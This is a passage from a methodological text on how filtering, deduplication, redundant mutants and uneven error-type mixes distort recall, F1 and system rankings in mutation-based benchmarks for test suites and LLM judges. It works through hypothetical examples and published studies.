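Zhang and Zhai gave their experts only the methods (functions that belong to a larger program) for which an LLM had failed to write a complete set of postconditions. In Python, these were 162 of the 297 sampled methods. The experts completed 75 and rejected 87. Eighteen of the rejected methods use iterators, objects whose contents can be read only once, so checking the result would use it up. For another 17, the check took too long. In Java, the experts rejected 24 of 234 sampled methods.

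Rejecting a method removes every mutant made from it, whatever the error type. The loss is greatest for error types, such as iterator-handling mistakes, that occur mainly in the kind of code being rejected. Removing individual mutants had a minor effect by comparison, eliminating 43 of the 2,957 mutants from the 75 completed methods.

Review may also remove subtle errors more often than obvious ones. In the FormalAlign evaluation, the experts' verdicts matched the benchmark's labels 79.6 percent of the time on average. The experts agreed with each other moderately, at 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A builder who kept only the items that a reviewer confirmed would lose about a fifth of them, presumably the less obvious ones. Some of those items should be removed because their labels are wrong. For example, an expert who correctly accepted the cone theorem with the unused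 variable would have been counted as wrong.

### Deduplication

Identical mutants count the same error more than once, so builders merge them, as Meng and colleagues did with repeated draws in VeriBugBench. Merging removes the most mutants from rules with few possible outcomes. A `>` can become only five other comparison operators, while a constant can become any other number. Applying a rule twenty times at one location would leave at most five distinct mutants from the comparison rule but could leave twenty from the constant rule.

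Two rules can also produce the same mutant. In `largest`, the index rule changes `xs[0]` to `xs[1]`, and so would a rule that adds one to any constant. Only one copy should stay, and the builder has to decide whether to label it an index error or a constant error. If the software keeps the first copy generated, the order of the rules determines the label, and the other type gets no mutant from that place.

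### Thinned types and lost types

A type is *thinned* if filtering removes most of its mutants and *lost* if it removes all of them. An evaluator can still estimate recall on a thinned type from the remaining mutants, and so can give that type more weight in the overall score, but the estimate may be rough. For example, FormalRx assigns a random tenth of its examples to the test set, which should therefore contain about six of the 58 integration errors. With six, each error would change recall on that type by about 17 percentage points.

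For a lost type, recall is zero divided by zero, and no weight can fix that. The possible damage depends on how much the type should count. Suppose it should make up a share *w* of the score, and the system's recall on the correctly weighted remainder is *R*. Recall on the full mix then lies between

(1 − *w*) × *R*  and  (1 − *w*) × *R* + *w*

With *R* at 80 percent and *w* at 10 percent, the range is 72 to 82 percent. The benchmark cannot narrow it.

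An error type may have no surviving mutants by chance. If none of 30 mutants survives, the true survival rate could still be as high as about 10 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level, so making a few hundred more might produce some usable ones. Making more doesn't help when the filter excludes a type by definition, as Zhang and Zhai exclude crashes.

When filtering removes an error type, good results on the remaining types are weak evidence about a model's ability to detect it. Wang and colleagues trained a model to detect wrong translations using mutants from FormalAlign's six rules, none of which is designed to alter quantifiers ("for all", "there exists") or logical connectives. The model found only 5 percent of the errors in the FormalRx test set, while a model trained on FormalRx's own categories found 84 percent. The training sets also differed in other ways, since one came from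 fixed rules and the other from an LLM. Still, the result shows that the ability to detect some errors can carry over poorly to others.

A builder could try to measure the effect of losing an error type by deleting that type from the finished benchmark. When Zhang and Zhai removed each of their fixed mutation rules in turn, the average share of complete postcondition sets rose by at most 0.4 percentage points in Python, from 5.2 percent, and 0.6 points in Java, from 21.1 percent. Removing all the LLM-written mutants had a larger effect. GPT-5's score rose from 25.5 to 30.9 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 20.7 to 29.4 percent, which reduced the gap between them from 4.8 points to 1.5. These experiments can only remove types that survived the filters, so they don't show how much the missing crash errors would have mattered.

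### When every removal is correct

A filter that removes only invalid items can still change the mix of error types. Suppose there are 100 changed comparisons, of which 60 are equivalent, and 100 deletions, of which 5 are equivalent. A perfect equivalence filter leaves 40 comparison errors and 95 deletions, so the share of comparison errors falls from 50 to about 30 percent.

A judge that catches 40 percent of comparison errors and 90 percent of deletions would score 75 percent on this benchmark, but 65 percent if the two types counted equally. Neither mix is automatically right, since the original 100 of each had no special justification either. Knowing that each mutant is valid does not tell us how much each type should count.

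Other filters also remove real errors, such as a boundary mistake that no test reaches or a missing invariant that produces an unexpected message. The builder discards these errors because the available checks can't confirm them or because they don't suit the task.

The reply is more convincing when the filter is compilation. If a judge will only see code that compiles, errors that stop compilation don't belong in its benchmark, and filtering them out may bring the mix of errors closer to what the judge will see in use. That depends on mutants failing to compile for the same reasons as real mistakes. In FormalRx, though, most failures came from differences between Lean versions.

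## How the most common error types decide the overall score

Filters change the mix of error types, and the mix matters because the usual overall score, the micro-average, weights each type by its number of mutants. Suppose *n*ₖ of a benchmark's *n* mutants belong to type *k*. The type's benchmark share is then *p*ₖ = *n*ₖ / *n*. A system with recall *r*ₖ on that type detects *n*ₖ × *r*ₖ of its mutants. Adding up the detections for every type and dividing by *n* gives

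overall recall = Σₖ *p*ₖ × *r*ₖ

where Σₖ means the sum over all types. One more point of recall on a type adds only *p*ₖ points to the score, and no type can move the score by more than its share. A system that finds all 58 of FormalRx's integration errors scores about 0.1 points higher than an otherwise identical system that finds none. In APRIL, by contrast, a system that repaired only the theorem swaps would score 59.5 percent.

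To compare two systems, subtract one sum from the other. If system A's recall on type *k* is *a*ₖ and system B's is *b*ₖ, then

A's lead = Σₖ *p*ₖ × (*a*ₖ − *b*ₖ)

A common error type affects the ranking of two systems only if they detect it at different rates. If both find 90 percent of a type that makes up most of the benchmark, that type pulls both scores toward 90 percent, and the ranking depends on the rarer types.

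### Four rules and two systems

A hypothetical benchmark has 1,000 seed examples and four mutation rules. Each rule makes one mutant from each seed example, so every error type starts with 1,000 mutants. The filters then keep 900 mutants with a deleted statement, 600 with a changed constant and 100 with a changed comparison. The fourth rule removes a lock that stops two parts of a program from changing the same data at once. The filters keep none of its mutants because the tests never trigger the resulting error.

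| Error type | Retained | Benchmark share | A's recall | B's recall | Contribution to A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 900 | 56.25% | 95% | 80% | +8.4 points |
| Constant | 600 | 37.5% | 80% | 75% | +1.9 points |
| Comparison | 100 | 6.25% | 20% | 70% | −3.1 points |
| Locking | 0 | 0% | unknown | unknown | none |

A detects 855 + 480 + 20 = 1,355 of the 1,600 mutants, and B detects 720 + 450 + 70 = 1,240. A has the higher micro-average (84.7 percent versus 77.5 percent), but B has the higher macro-average over the three remaining types (75.0 percent versus 65.0 percent).

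B's 50-point advantage on comparison errors is by far the largest difference between the two systems, but it adds only 3.1 points to B's micro-average, while A's 15-point advantage on deletions adds 8.4 points to A's. If the filters had removed the same fraction of each of these three types, the micro-average would have equalled the macro-average and B would have come first.

Because of these shares, one more point of recall on deletions raises the score as much as nine more points on comparisons. A developer who tunes A to this benchmark therefore has little reason to work on its obvious weakness.

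### The share at which the ranking flips

With two error types, the exact turning point is easy to find. Let *p* be the share of type 1. Suppose A leads by *d*₁ points on type 1 and B leads by *d*₂ points on type 2. Then

A's lead = *p* × *d*₁ − (1 − *p*) × *d*₂

which is zero when

*p* = *d*₂ / (*d*₁ + *d*₂)

A ranks first above that share, and B ranks first below it. A system that leads on every error type ranks first under any mix.

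Counting only deletions and comparisons, A and B tie when deletions make up 50 / (15 + 50), or 77 percent, of the mutants. The two rules made equal numbers of mutants, so deletions started at 50 percent, where B leads, but ended at 90 percent, where A leads.

The calculation also works for all three remaining types if deletions and constants stay at 900 and 600. Those two types give A a lead of 165 detections (135 + 30), and each comparison mutant reduces it by half a detection on average. The systems would therefore tie if 330 comparison mutants had survived the filter instead of 100. If the ranking depends on whether 10 or 33 percent of them survive, the builder should probably check why the filter rejected the other 900 comparison mutants before publishing a winner.

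### Bias against a target mix

An overall score is biased only relative to a *target mix*, the shares of error types that the score should represent. (How to choose those shares is a separate question, which a later section takes up.) If type *k* should have share *q*ₖ, the bias is the benchmark score minus the score under the target mix:

bias = Σₖ (*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ) × *r*ₖ

Some types have more than their target share and others have less. The total excess must equal the total shortfall, because both sets of shares add up to one. Call this total *D*. The formula then becomes

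bias = *D* × (average recall on over-represented types − average recall on under-represented types)

with each type weighted by the size of its excess or shortfall. The bias is zero if the two mixes are identical or if these two averages are equal. The averages are always equal for a system with the same recall on every type, so no mix can bias its score.

If the target in the example gives the three remaining types equal shares, deletions and constants are over-represented, comparisons are under-represented, and *D* is 27.1 percent. A's average recall is 92.7 percent on the over-represented types and 20 percent on comparisons, so its bias is 19.7 points. B's averages are 79.2 and 70 percent, so its bias is only 2.5 points. The ranking changes because these biases differ. If both scores had been 19.7 points too high, the order would still have been right.

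The formula also suggests the usual direction of the bias. If the system under evaluation is itself a test suite, it will often miss the same kinds of errors that a test-based filter discards, so the under-represented types will have low recall and the overall score will be too high. The link between missed and discarded errors is weaker for an LLM judge that reads the code without running it, because the judge may easily spot a changed comparison that is hard to trigger with a test.

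### When one type has no survivors

The macro-averages above left out locking errors. If the target mix gives all four types equal weight, and recall on locking errors could be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, A's score lies between 48.8 and 73.8 percent and B's between 56.3 and 81.3 percent. These ranges overlap, so we can't tell from the benchmark which system is better under this mix.

B stays ahead unless A's recall on locking errors exceeds B's by more than 30 points. Anyone who thinks such a gap is unlikely has some reason to prefer B, but the benchmark results don't establish that it is unlikely, and the two systems already differ by 50 points on comparisons.

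More generally, suppose a lost type should have weight *w* and one system leads by *L* on the correctly weighted remainder. The order is certain only if

*L* > *w* / (1 − *w*)

If locking errors carried a quarter of the weight, B would need a lead of more than 33 points on the other types to score higher overall. Its lead of 10 points would be enough only if locking errors deserved less than about 9 percent of the weight.

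### How much real systems differ by error type

An uneven mix of error types would matter little if systems had similar recall on every type. But some automatic measures of translation quality cannot detect certain errors because of how they are calculated. ROUGE-1 scores a text by counting the individual words it shares with a reference text. Swapping two words doesn't change the count, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get the same score.

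In *Contextual Metric Meta-Evaluation by Measuring Local Metric Accuracy*, Deviyani and Diaz (2025) tested this and other metrics on machine translations that they had degraded in nine ways, such as removing a word, inserting one, or adding a negation. They counted how often each metric scored the original above the degraded version. ROUGE-1 never scored the original higher when words had been swapped, whichever system produced the translation, but it did for some translations degraded in other ways.

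They also describe a deliberately useless metric that scores a translation by its length. It is always right when the error is a missing word and never right when the error is an inserted word or a swap. It scores 33 percent when the three kinds of error are equally common. By the weighted sum, its score on any mix of the three equals the share of missing words, so it would score 90 percent on a benchmark where 90 percent of the errors are missing words.

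To reduce such effects, Deviyani and Diaz apply four randomly chosen kinds of damage to each translation. Their results for metrics such as ROUGE-1 vary less when they combine more kinds. This makes the score less dependent on any one choice, but it doesn't remove the blind spot. Some kinds also can't be applied to every sentence. For example, a name can only be replaced in a sentence that contains one.

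A small invented table in the same paper shows that any of three metrics can come first, depending on the mix of settings. Metric A is right 90 percent of the time in the first two settings and 30 percent in the third. Metric B is right 70 percent of the time in all three. Metric C is right 30 percent of the time in the first two and 90 percent in the third. With equal weights, A and B tie at 70 percent and C gets 50. A comes first if the third setting makes up less than a third of the data, B if it makes up between one third and two thirds, and C if it makes up more than two thirds.

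LLMs show large differences too. MLIRBench, the benchmark of edited compiler programs, groups its edits into five levels. Maganti and colleagues intended these to become harder from the first to the fifth. They scored nine LLMs from 0 to 100, averaging marks for the predicted relationship between the two programs, the predicted outputs and the explanation. Four of the nine show the pattern:

| Level of edit | Pairs | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GLM 5.1 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
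|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Renaming and formatting | 385 | 68.2 | 63.8 | 59.3 | 59.1 |
| 2. Changed parameters | 307 | 68.6 | 60.7 | 58.4 | 56.7 |
| 3. Substituted operators | 344 | 72.8 | 65.4 | 61.5 | 56.3 |
| 4. Changed structure | 384 | 67.6 | 65.1 | 61.7 | 60.5 |
| 5. Edits meant to make the program invalid | 345 | 94.9 | 59.1 | 32.8 | 53.6 |

Gemini did better on the fifth level than on any other, while all eight other models did worst on it. Maganti and colleagues conclude that their levels don't form a uniform order of difficulty.

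Only one in five pairs is at the fifth level, but that level accounts for about 7 of the 11 points by which Gemini leads Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also decides the order of GLM 5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. GLM leads on each of the first four levels, by an average of 2.0 points, but trails by 20.8 points on the fifth. When the levels are weighted by their number of pairs, Haiku leads by about 2.5 points. GLM would lead if the fifth level made up less than about 9 percent of the benchmark.

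MLIRBench keeps invalid programs because recognising them is one of its tasks. At the fifth level, 338 of the 345 edited programs failed compilation or validation. A benchmark restricted to programs that compile would therefore exclude almost all of that level's programs and would rank GLM first.

However, levels don't capture every difference between pairs. In a check of the scoring on 100 pairs, GLM did score higher than Haiku, 50.5 to 47.0. But Gemini scored only 62.5, lower than its average at any level. Reweighting the levels can't produce a score that low, so the sampled pairs must also have been harder than others at the same level.

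A high overall score can hide a weakness on the errors that matter most to a tester. On MLIRBench, Gemini named the right relationship (equivalent, different or invalid) for 92.65 percent of all program pairs, but for only 68.73 percent of the pairs in which both programs ran and gave different results. Those pairs make up 16 percent of the benchmark and are the closest match to the mutants in most error-detection benchmarks.

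Evidence on how often the mix of error types changes rankings comes from ordinary question-and-answer benchmarks, where subjects take the place of error types. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) compares 15 open-weight LLMs and finds that 29.5 percent of model pairs change order between science questions and questions on art and sports. Across sets of 1,000 questions drawn with four sampling methods, a model's accuracy varied between methods by an average of 3.4 points in English and 5.0 in Korean. Shifts of this size can easily reorder models with similar scores but will rarely move the best model to the bottom.

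Deviyani and Diaz also found that speech recognition metrics varied in accuracy from speaker to speaker but mostly kept the same ranking, which they attribute to the metrics' similar designs. They compared speakers rather than error types, but the result fits the formula. If systems' results rise and fall together, a different mix changes all their scores but not their ranking.

### Precision and F1 also depend on the number of clean examples

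Recall doesn't count false alarms, so many benchmarks also report *precision*, the share of flagged examples that really contain an error, or *F1*, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Both depend on how many clean examples the builder includes. Let *r* be overall recall, *f* the false-positive rate, and *c* the number of clean examples per mutant. For every mutant in the benchmark, the system then makes *r* correct detections and *f* × *c* false alarms on average, so

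precision = *r* / (*r* + *fc*)

F1 = 2*r* / (1 + *r* + *fc*)

Adding clean examples produces more false alarms, which lowers precision and F1 even if the system is as good as before. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) gives an example in which precision falls from 88.9 percent to 0.8 percent as the share of positive cases falls from a half to one in a thousand. Its figures match a system whose recall stays at 80 percent and whose false-positive rate stays at 10 percent. For the same reason, F1 can't show which of two datasets is harder. *Anomaly Detection* (2021) constructs a hard dataset on which a method gets a higher F1 than on an easy one, by changing only the share of anomalies.

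In benchmarks with injected errors, the filters help set this ratio. Suppose the builder of the four-rule benchmark includes each of the 1,000 seed examples once as a clean example. With 1,600 mutants, *c* is 1,000/1,600, or 0.625. Suppose also that A wrongly flags 20 percent of the clean examples and B wrongly flags 10 percent.

| Clean examples per mutant | A's F1 | B's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.625 | 85.9% | 84.4% |
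| 1.25 | 80.8% | 81.6% |
| 10 | 44.0% | 55.9% |

The second row shows what would happen if a stricter filter randomly removed half the mutants of every type. The mix of error types and each system's recall would stay the same, but B would overtake A. The ranking changes at about one clean example per mutant.

The mix of examples can also decide which of two real judges scores higher. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges that look for safety violations in 1,000 LLM responses, 83 of which contain one. The first judge finds 76 percent of the violations and wrongly flags 15 percent of the clean responses. The second finds 57 percent and wrongly flags 8 percent. The second judge has the higher F1, about 47 percent compared with 45 percent. If there were fewer than about eight clean responses per violation, the first would have the higher F1.

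Collot and colleagues recommend *balanced accuracy* instead, the average of recall and the share of clean examples that the judge correctly leaves alone. The first judge scores 81 percent and the second 75 percent, whatever the number of clean examples. Collot and colleagues consider judges that are used to estimate how often different LLMs misbehave. If an LLM's true violation rate is *x*, the judge will report *rx* + *f*(1 − *x*). The reported difference between two LLMs is therefore *r* − *f* times the true difference, so a judge with a larger *r* − *f* preserves more of it. Balanced accuracy ranks judges in the same order as *r* − *f*, which is also the measure Ghafouri uses for clinical judges. The second judge might still be the better choice for someone who has to investigate every alarm.

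Balanced accuracy corrects for the number of clean examples but not for the mix of error types, because its recall is still a sum weighted by how common each type is. In the four-rule benchmark, B leads A by 1.4 points of balanced accuracy under the benchmark's mix and by 10 points if the three remaining types count equally.

Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, shows that macro-averaged recall stays the same when class sizes change, because it equals the accuracy a system would have if every class were the same size. Macro-averaged precision and F1 still depend on class sizes, because false alarms for one class come from examples of other classes. So if a benchmark asks systems to name the error type and reports macro-F1, the uneven survival of error types still affects the score.

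### Comparing scores from different versions

Builders often change a benchmark after publishing it, for example by repairing a filter or adding a rule, which changes the mix of error types. As a result, a system can improve on every error type and still get a lower overall score on the new version.

Suppose the builder of the four-rule benchmark writes better tests, and 900 comparison mutants now survive instead of 100. The other types stay the same, so the new version has 2,400 mutants. Meanwhile, A's developers release an improved system:

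| | Deletion | Constant | Comparison | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old A on the old version | 95% | 80% | 20% | 84.7% |
| New A on the new version | 97% | 85% | 40% | 72.6% |
| Old A on the new version | 95% | 80% | 20% | 63.1% |

The published scores fall by 12.1 points although the new system is better on all three error types. As the last row shows, the new mix lowers the old system's score by 21.6 points, and the new system's improvements raise it by 9.5. On the old version, the same improvements would raise the score by only 4.3 points, to 88.9 percent. Because the size of the gain depends on the mix, even a fair comparison has to specify which mix it uses.

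This is a case of *Simpson's paradox*, in which a relationship that holds in every subgroup disappears or reverses in the combined data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives an example from early in the Covid-19 pandemic. The fatality rate among known cases was higher in Italy than in China overall, but higher in China within each age group. This happened because the age mix of cases differed between the countries, as the mix of error types does between the two versions.

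The paradox can't occur if both systems are tested on the same mutants, because the weights are then identical and a system that leads on every type must lead overall. The reversal between A and B was not an example of the paradox, because each system was better on some types and the two averages weighted those types differently. If the systems are tested on different mixes of types, a reversal is still impossible when one system's lowest score on any type is higher than the other's highest. Otherwise, some choice of group sizes will produce a reversal. Here a reversal is possible because the new system's 40 percent on comparisons is well below the old one's 95 percent on deletions.

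The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations in which the chance of a reversal in randomly generated data was 3 percent or less. That figure is a poor guide to benchmark versions because they don't change at random. Builders often revise a benchmark because systems have begun to score too well, and they add the kinds of error that systems still miss.

The mix of error types can also differ between systems tested on the same version. If LLMs fail to return usable answers for some mutants and the evaluator leaves those out of the averages, each system is scored on a different mix. A system that fails mostly on long, difficult programs would be scored on fewer of the error types common in them and might gain several points. In MLIRBench, Maganti and colleagues exclude unusable answers from the averages for predicted outputs and explanations but count them as wrong when they calculate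 the share of correct labels. Gemini had only five such answers, too few to matter. An evaluator with hundreds could count them all as misses, which would keep every system on the same mix.

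## Selection and repetition within one error type

Publishing 500 mutants of every error type would avoid an uneven mix, but recall could still be much more trustworthy for one type than for another. One type's 500 mutants might include nearly every error its rule produced, each in a different program. Another type's might be only the most visible tenth of the errors its rule produced, with ten mutants from each of 50 programs. Both types would count equally in the overall score.

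### Filters keep the more visible errors

A comparison rule makes both boundary changes, such as `<` to `<=`, and reversals, such as `<` to `>`. Tests often miss boundary changes but usually detect reversals. Suppose the rule makes 100 of each, all of them real errors, and a test-based filter keeps 20 boundary changes and 90 reversals. A judge that detects 40 percent of boundary changes and 90 percent of reversals has a recall of 65 percent on the original 200 errors, but 81 percent on the 110 that remain.

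In general, let *s* be an error's chance of passing the filters and *r* the system's chance of detecting it. In a large benchmark,

recall on the survivors = average *r* + covariance(*s*, *r*) / average *s*

where both averages cover all the errors that the rule made. The covariance is positive if the errors more likely to survive are also easier to detect. In the example it is 0.0875 and the average survival rate is 0.55, which gives the 16-point difference. The covariance will usually be positive for a test suite, but it could have either sign for an LLM that reads the code.

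Making more mutants doesn't remove this bias. In the earlier four-rule example, the filters kept 900 of 1,000 deletions but only 100 of 1,000 changed comparisons. The builder could generate 9,000 changed comparisons to get 900 of those as well. The counts would then match, but the comparison errors would still come only from the tenth that the tests could reach. Giving comparison errors more weight has the same limitation. Reporting boundary changes and reversals separately would avoid the bias in the example above, but only because all the errors within each group are equally easy to detect.

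### Some seed examples are harder than others

A mutation rule can only change code that contains the right construct, so the rule also determines which seed examples are used. Suppose a judge finds 90 percent of errors in short programs and 50 percent in long ones, whatever the error type. If half of the deletion mutants come from long programs, its recall on deletions is 70 percent. If 80 percent of the comparison mutants come from long programs, its recall on comparisons is 58 percent. The 12-point gap is due entirely to program length, since the judge is equally good at finding both types of error in programs of similar length.

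Xu, Lawrence and colleagues (2025), in *RE-IMAGINE*, checked for this effect in a benchmark of reasoning. An LLM reads a short Python function and an input and has to predict the output. The seed examples are the 800 functions of an existing benchmark, CRUXEval, and each mutant is a new question with its own correct answer, not an error to find. None of the five mutation rules applies to much more than half of the functions:

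| Rule | Change | Functions it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Mutate Value | Alters a number or flips a true/false value | 56.6% |
| Redefine Function | Wraps a called function in a new one | 54.1% |
| Replace Operator | Swaps an operator for its inverse or negation | 50.6% |
| Swap Conditional | Exchanges the two branches of a condition, or negates it | 42.5% |
| Mutate String | Replaces a string with random characters | 30.3% |

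At least one rule applies to 88.9 percent of the functions.

Comparing an LLM's accuracy on one rule's mutants with its accuracy on all 800 originals would mix the effect of the mutation with the effect of the choice of functions. Xu and colleagues therefore also calculated *matched* accuracy, the LLM's accuracy on the unmutated versions of only those functions to which the rule applies. The total drop then splits into two parts:

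full-set accuracy − mutant accuracy = (full-set accuracy − matched accuracy) + (matched accuracy − mutant accuracy)

If an LLM scored 80 percent on all the originals, 72 percent on the matched originals and 60 percent on the mutants, 8 points of the 20-point drop would come from the choice of functions and 12 from the mutation.

Across ten LLMs, matched accuracy was lower than full-set accuracy for some rules, and the gap was largest for Mutate String. Functions with strings to replace were therefore harder even before mutation. The LLMs did worse still on the mutants, so the harder functions explain only part of the drop in accuracy.

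Xu and colleagues see the rest as a sign that the LLMs had partly memorised the public benchmark. They may be right, but matching controls only for the original function, and a string of random characters may be harder for an LLM to process than the word it replaced. Xu and colleagues also kept only mutants that ran without errors and returned a value within five seconds, so the mutants are a selected group.

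In an error-detection benchmark, the nearest equivalent of matched accuracy is the false-positive rate on the seed examples to which a rule applies. This rate is worth reporting but measures something slightly different, because a judge can correctly pass a long program and still overlook an error in a mutant of it. A more direct check compares two error types only on the seed examples to which both rules apply, using one mutant of each type per seed example. In the example with short and long programs, this would remove the 12-point gap.

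The drawback of this check is that it ignores every other seed example. Xu and colleagues accepted this drawback in another part of their study, where LLMs have to find loop invariants. They used 250 programs for which a verification tool could confirm the original invariant in every mutated version. All the mutations therefore cover the same programs and are easy to compare, but the results may not hold for programs where a mutation prevents the tool from confirming the invariant.

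### Redundant mutants

Mutants of one type can also repeat each other. One mutant *subsumes* another if every test that detects the first also detects the second. The second is then *redundant*, because its detection adds no information once a test has detected the first. Just and Schweiggert, in *Higher Accuracy and Lower Run Time*, worked out which mutants of a logical expression are redundant. For `a and b`, they consider ten replacements, each of which gives a wrong result for some combination of *a* and *b*:

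| Replacement | Both false | Only *b* true | Only *a* true | Both true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `False` | | | | wrong |
| `a` | | | wrong | |
| `b` | | wrong | | |
| `a == b` | wrong | | | |
| `a or b` | | wrong | wrong | |
| `a != b` | | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| `True` | wrong | wrong | wrong | |
| `not (a and b)` | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| `(not a) and b` | | wrong | | wrong |
| `a and (not b)` | | | wrong | wrong |

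Each of the first four mutants is wrong for exactly one combination, and together they cover all four. A test suite that detects these four must try every combination, so it also detects the other six, which are redundant. A suite that tries only the case where both are true detects five of the ten mutants (50 percent) but only one of these four (25 percent).

Just and Schweiggert show in the same way that three of the seven replacements for a comparison operator are enough. For the `largest` function from the first section, two are enough. Replacing its `>` with `False` or `==` makes it return the first number in the list, `!=` or `True` makes it return the last, and `<` or `<=` makes it return the smallest. (The seventh replacement, `>=`, is equivalent.) Any list that detects one of the first four mutants also detects the last two, so it is enough to keep one mutant that returns the first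 number and one that returns the last. A test on `[7, 3, 5]` detects four of the six non-equivalent mutants but only one of those two.

These results hold when the expression is evaluated once, but may not hold when a loop evaluates it repeatedly. For example, suppose a function counts the positive numbers in a list by testing `x > 0`. According to the rule for comparisons, replacing the test with `False` subsumes replacing `>` with `<`. On the list `[4, -2]`, the correct count is 1. The `False` mutant returns 0, but the `<` mutant counts the negative numbers and also returns 1. A test on this list therefore detects the `False` mutant but not the `<` mutant.

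### What redundancy did to scores in ten Java programs

Just and Schweiggert measured the effect on ten Java programs with 410,000 lines of code. They removed the redundant mutants made by three rules, which change logical connectors, change comparisons and insert negations. This cut the total number of mutants by 27 percent. They then scored two test suites for each program, one written by its developers and one generated automatically by the tool EvoSuite.

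All 20 scores fell. Over all the programs together, the developers' score fell from 67.9 to 64.4 percent, a relative drop of 5.2 percent, and the generated tests' score fell from 54.7 to 48.5 percent, a relative drop of 11 percent. The redundant mutants had helped the generated tests more, and in one program, a library called jaxen, this changed the ranking:

| Result for jaxen | Developers' tests | Generated tests |
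|---|---|---|
| Score with all mutants | 55.6% | 64.3% |
| Score without redundant mutants | 47.1% | 46.1% |
| Share of all mutants that the suite runs | 65% | 73% |
| Share of non-redundant mutants that the suite runs | 66% | 67% |

Removing the redundant mutants, which added no new information, left the developers' tests running 30 percent fewer mutants and the generated tests running 37 percent fewer. Given the drop in scores that the paper reports, the generated tests must have detected about 95 percent of the redundant mutants they ran, compared with about 75 percent for the developers' tests. Nearly all of the generated tests' lead came from redundant mutants.

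It is less certain that the developers' tests came out ahead than that the generated tests lost their lead. Each score counts only the mutants whose altered code the suite runs, so the two scores are based on different sets of mutants. Multiplying each score by the share of mutants that the suite runs puts both on the same set. With all mutants included, the developers' tests then detect about 36 percent and the generated tests about 47 percent. Without the redundant mutants, both detect about 31 percent. None of the other nine programs showed a clear reversal.

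Papadakis, Henard and colleagues studied the problem on a larger scale in *Threats to the validity of mutation-based test assessment* (2016). They warned that redundant mutants risk "artificially inflating the apparent ability of a test technique to detect faults", as quoted in *Dynamic Mutant Subsumption Analysis using LittleDarwin* (2018). *Freeing Testers from Polluting Test Objectives* (2017) cites their evidence that accounting for such mutants can change an experiment's conclusions. Papadakis and colleagues estimated the chance of this at more than 60 percent for an arbitrary experiment. Just and Schweiggert found a much lower rate, with one clear reversal in ten programs, but they removed only the redundancy they could derive from three rules and left most mutants in place.

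### Whether to remove them

Researchers can also identify redundant mutants from test results instead of from the code. Laurent, Ventresque and colleagues (2016) did this in *Assessing and Improving the Mutation Testing Practice of PIT* because a changed expression may never affect the program's output. Their algorithm first drops mutants that no test detects and keeps only one from each group that exactly the same tests detect. It then repeatedly picks the mutant whose detection implies the detection of the most others and removes those others, until none are left to pick. They report scores on both the full set of mutants and the picked ones.

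Such methods usually leave very few mutants. *Cerebro* (Garg, Ojdanic and colleagues, 2021) found that only about 10 percent of the mutants in 48 C programs were needed. This figure depends on the available tests, and a small set of tests makes too many mutants look redundant. With a single test, all the mutants it detects would look like copies of each other. Dropping mutants that no test detects also brings back the selection problem.

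The case for removing redundant mutants is weaker for a benchmark that evaluates LLM judges. Subsumption describes what happens when tests run a program, but a judge that reads the code might notice that `a == b` is wrong and still overlook `a or b`, so its result on the second mutant is new information. The redundant mutant may also be the more realistic one, since writing `or` instead of `and` is an easy mistake, while few people would write `a == b` by accident. A set of only non-redundant mutants measures how thorough a test suite is, but it may be a poor sample of the errors people make.

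Removing redundant mutants also changes the mix of error types. All three negation mutants in the table are redundant, so a benchmark that counts negation as a separate error type would get none from such expressions. It is safer to filter out mutants that don't compile before looking for redundancy, because a redundant mutant may stop being redundant once others are rejected. Just and Schweiggert describe a common Java pattern in which the second half of a condition gives a variable its first value. The compiler then rejects four of the ten replacements, including `False` and `a`. Without those two, no remaining mutant subsumes `a and (not b)`, so it is no longer redundant. A builder who removed redundant mutants before compiling would have discarded it.

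### Many mutants from one seed example

Mutants of the same seed example usually have related results, even when none is redundant. A judge that misunderstands a program may miss every error in it. A test suite misses every mutant in code it never runs. For trove, another of the ten Java programs, the developers' tests ran only 8 percent of the mutants.

The usual formula for the uncertainty of a recall assumes that each mutant is an independent trial. Suppose instead that a benchmark has *n* mutants, with *m* from each seed example. Let *r* be the system's recall, and let ρ be the correlation between its results on two mutants of the same seed example. If ρ is 0, the result on one gives no information about the other. If ρ is 1, the system always detects all of a seed example's mutants or none. Then

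variance of recall = *r*(1 − *r*)/*n* × (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

The first part is the usual formula. The second part appears because each mutant's result varies together with those of the *m* − 1 others from the same seed example. The standard error is the square root of the variance. For a recall of 80 percent on 500 mutants:

| Seed examples | Mutants from each | ρ | Standard error | Independent mutants with the same precision |
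|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | any | 1.8 points | 500 |
| 50 | 10 | 0.1 | 2.5 points | 263 |
| 50 | 10 | 0.5 | 4.2 points | 91 |
| 50 | 10 | 1 | 5.7 points | 50 |

With ρ at 0.5, an evaluator who ignored the clustering would report a 95 percent interval of about 3.5 points either side of the recall, when the correct margin is about 8. More mutants from the same programs would hardly narrow the correct interval, because however many the builder adds, 50 seed examples can never give a more precise estimate than 50/ρ independent mutants would, which is 100 here. Adding new seed examples would narrow it much more.

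Unequal numbers make the problem worse. If seed example *g* has *m*<sub>g</sub> mutants, the factor becomes

1 + ρ × (Σ *m*<sub>g</sub>² / *n* − 1)

where Σ means the sum over all seed examples. The C++ rule for lambda expressions described earlier had 190 opportunities, 189 of them in one project. Treating each project as one cluster, and with ρ at only 0.1, a benchmark made from all 190 would be about as precise as 10 independent mutants.

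Evaluators don't need to know ρ if they know which seed example each mutant came from. If the system detects *d*<sub>g</sub> of the *m*<sub>g</sub> mutants from seed example *g*, then

standard error ≈ √(Σ (*d*<sub>g</sub> − *r* × *m*<sub>g</sub>)²) / *n*

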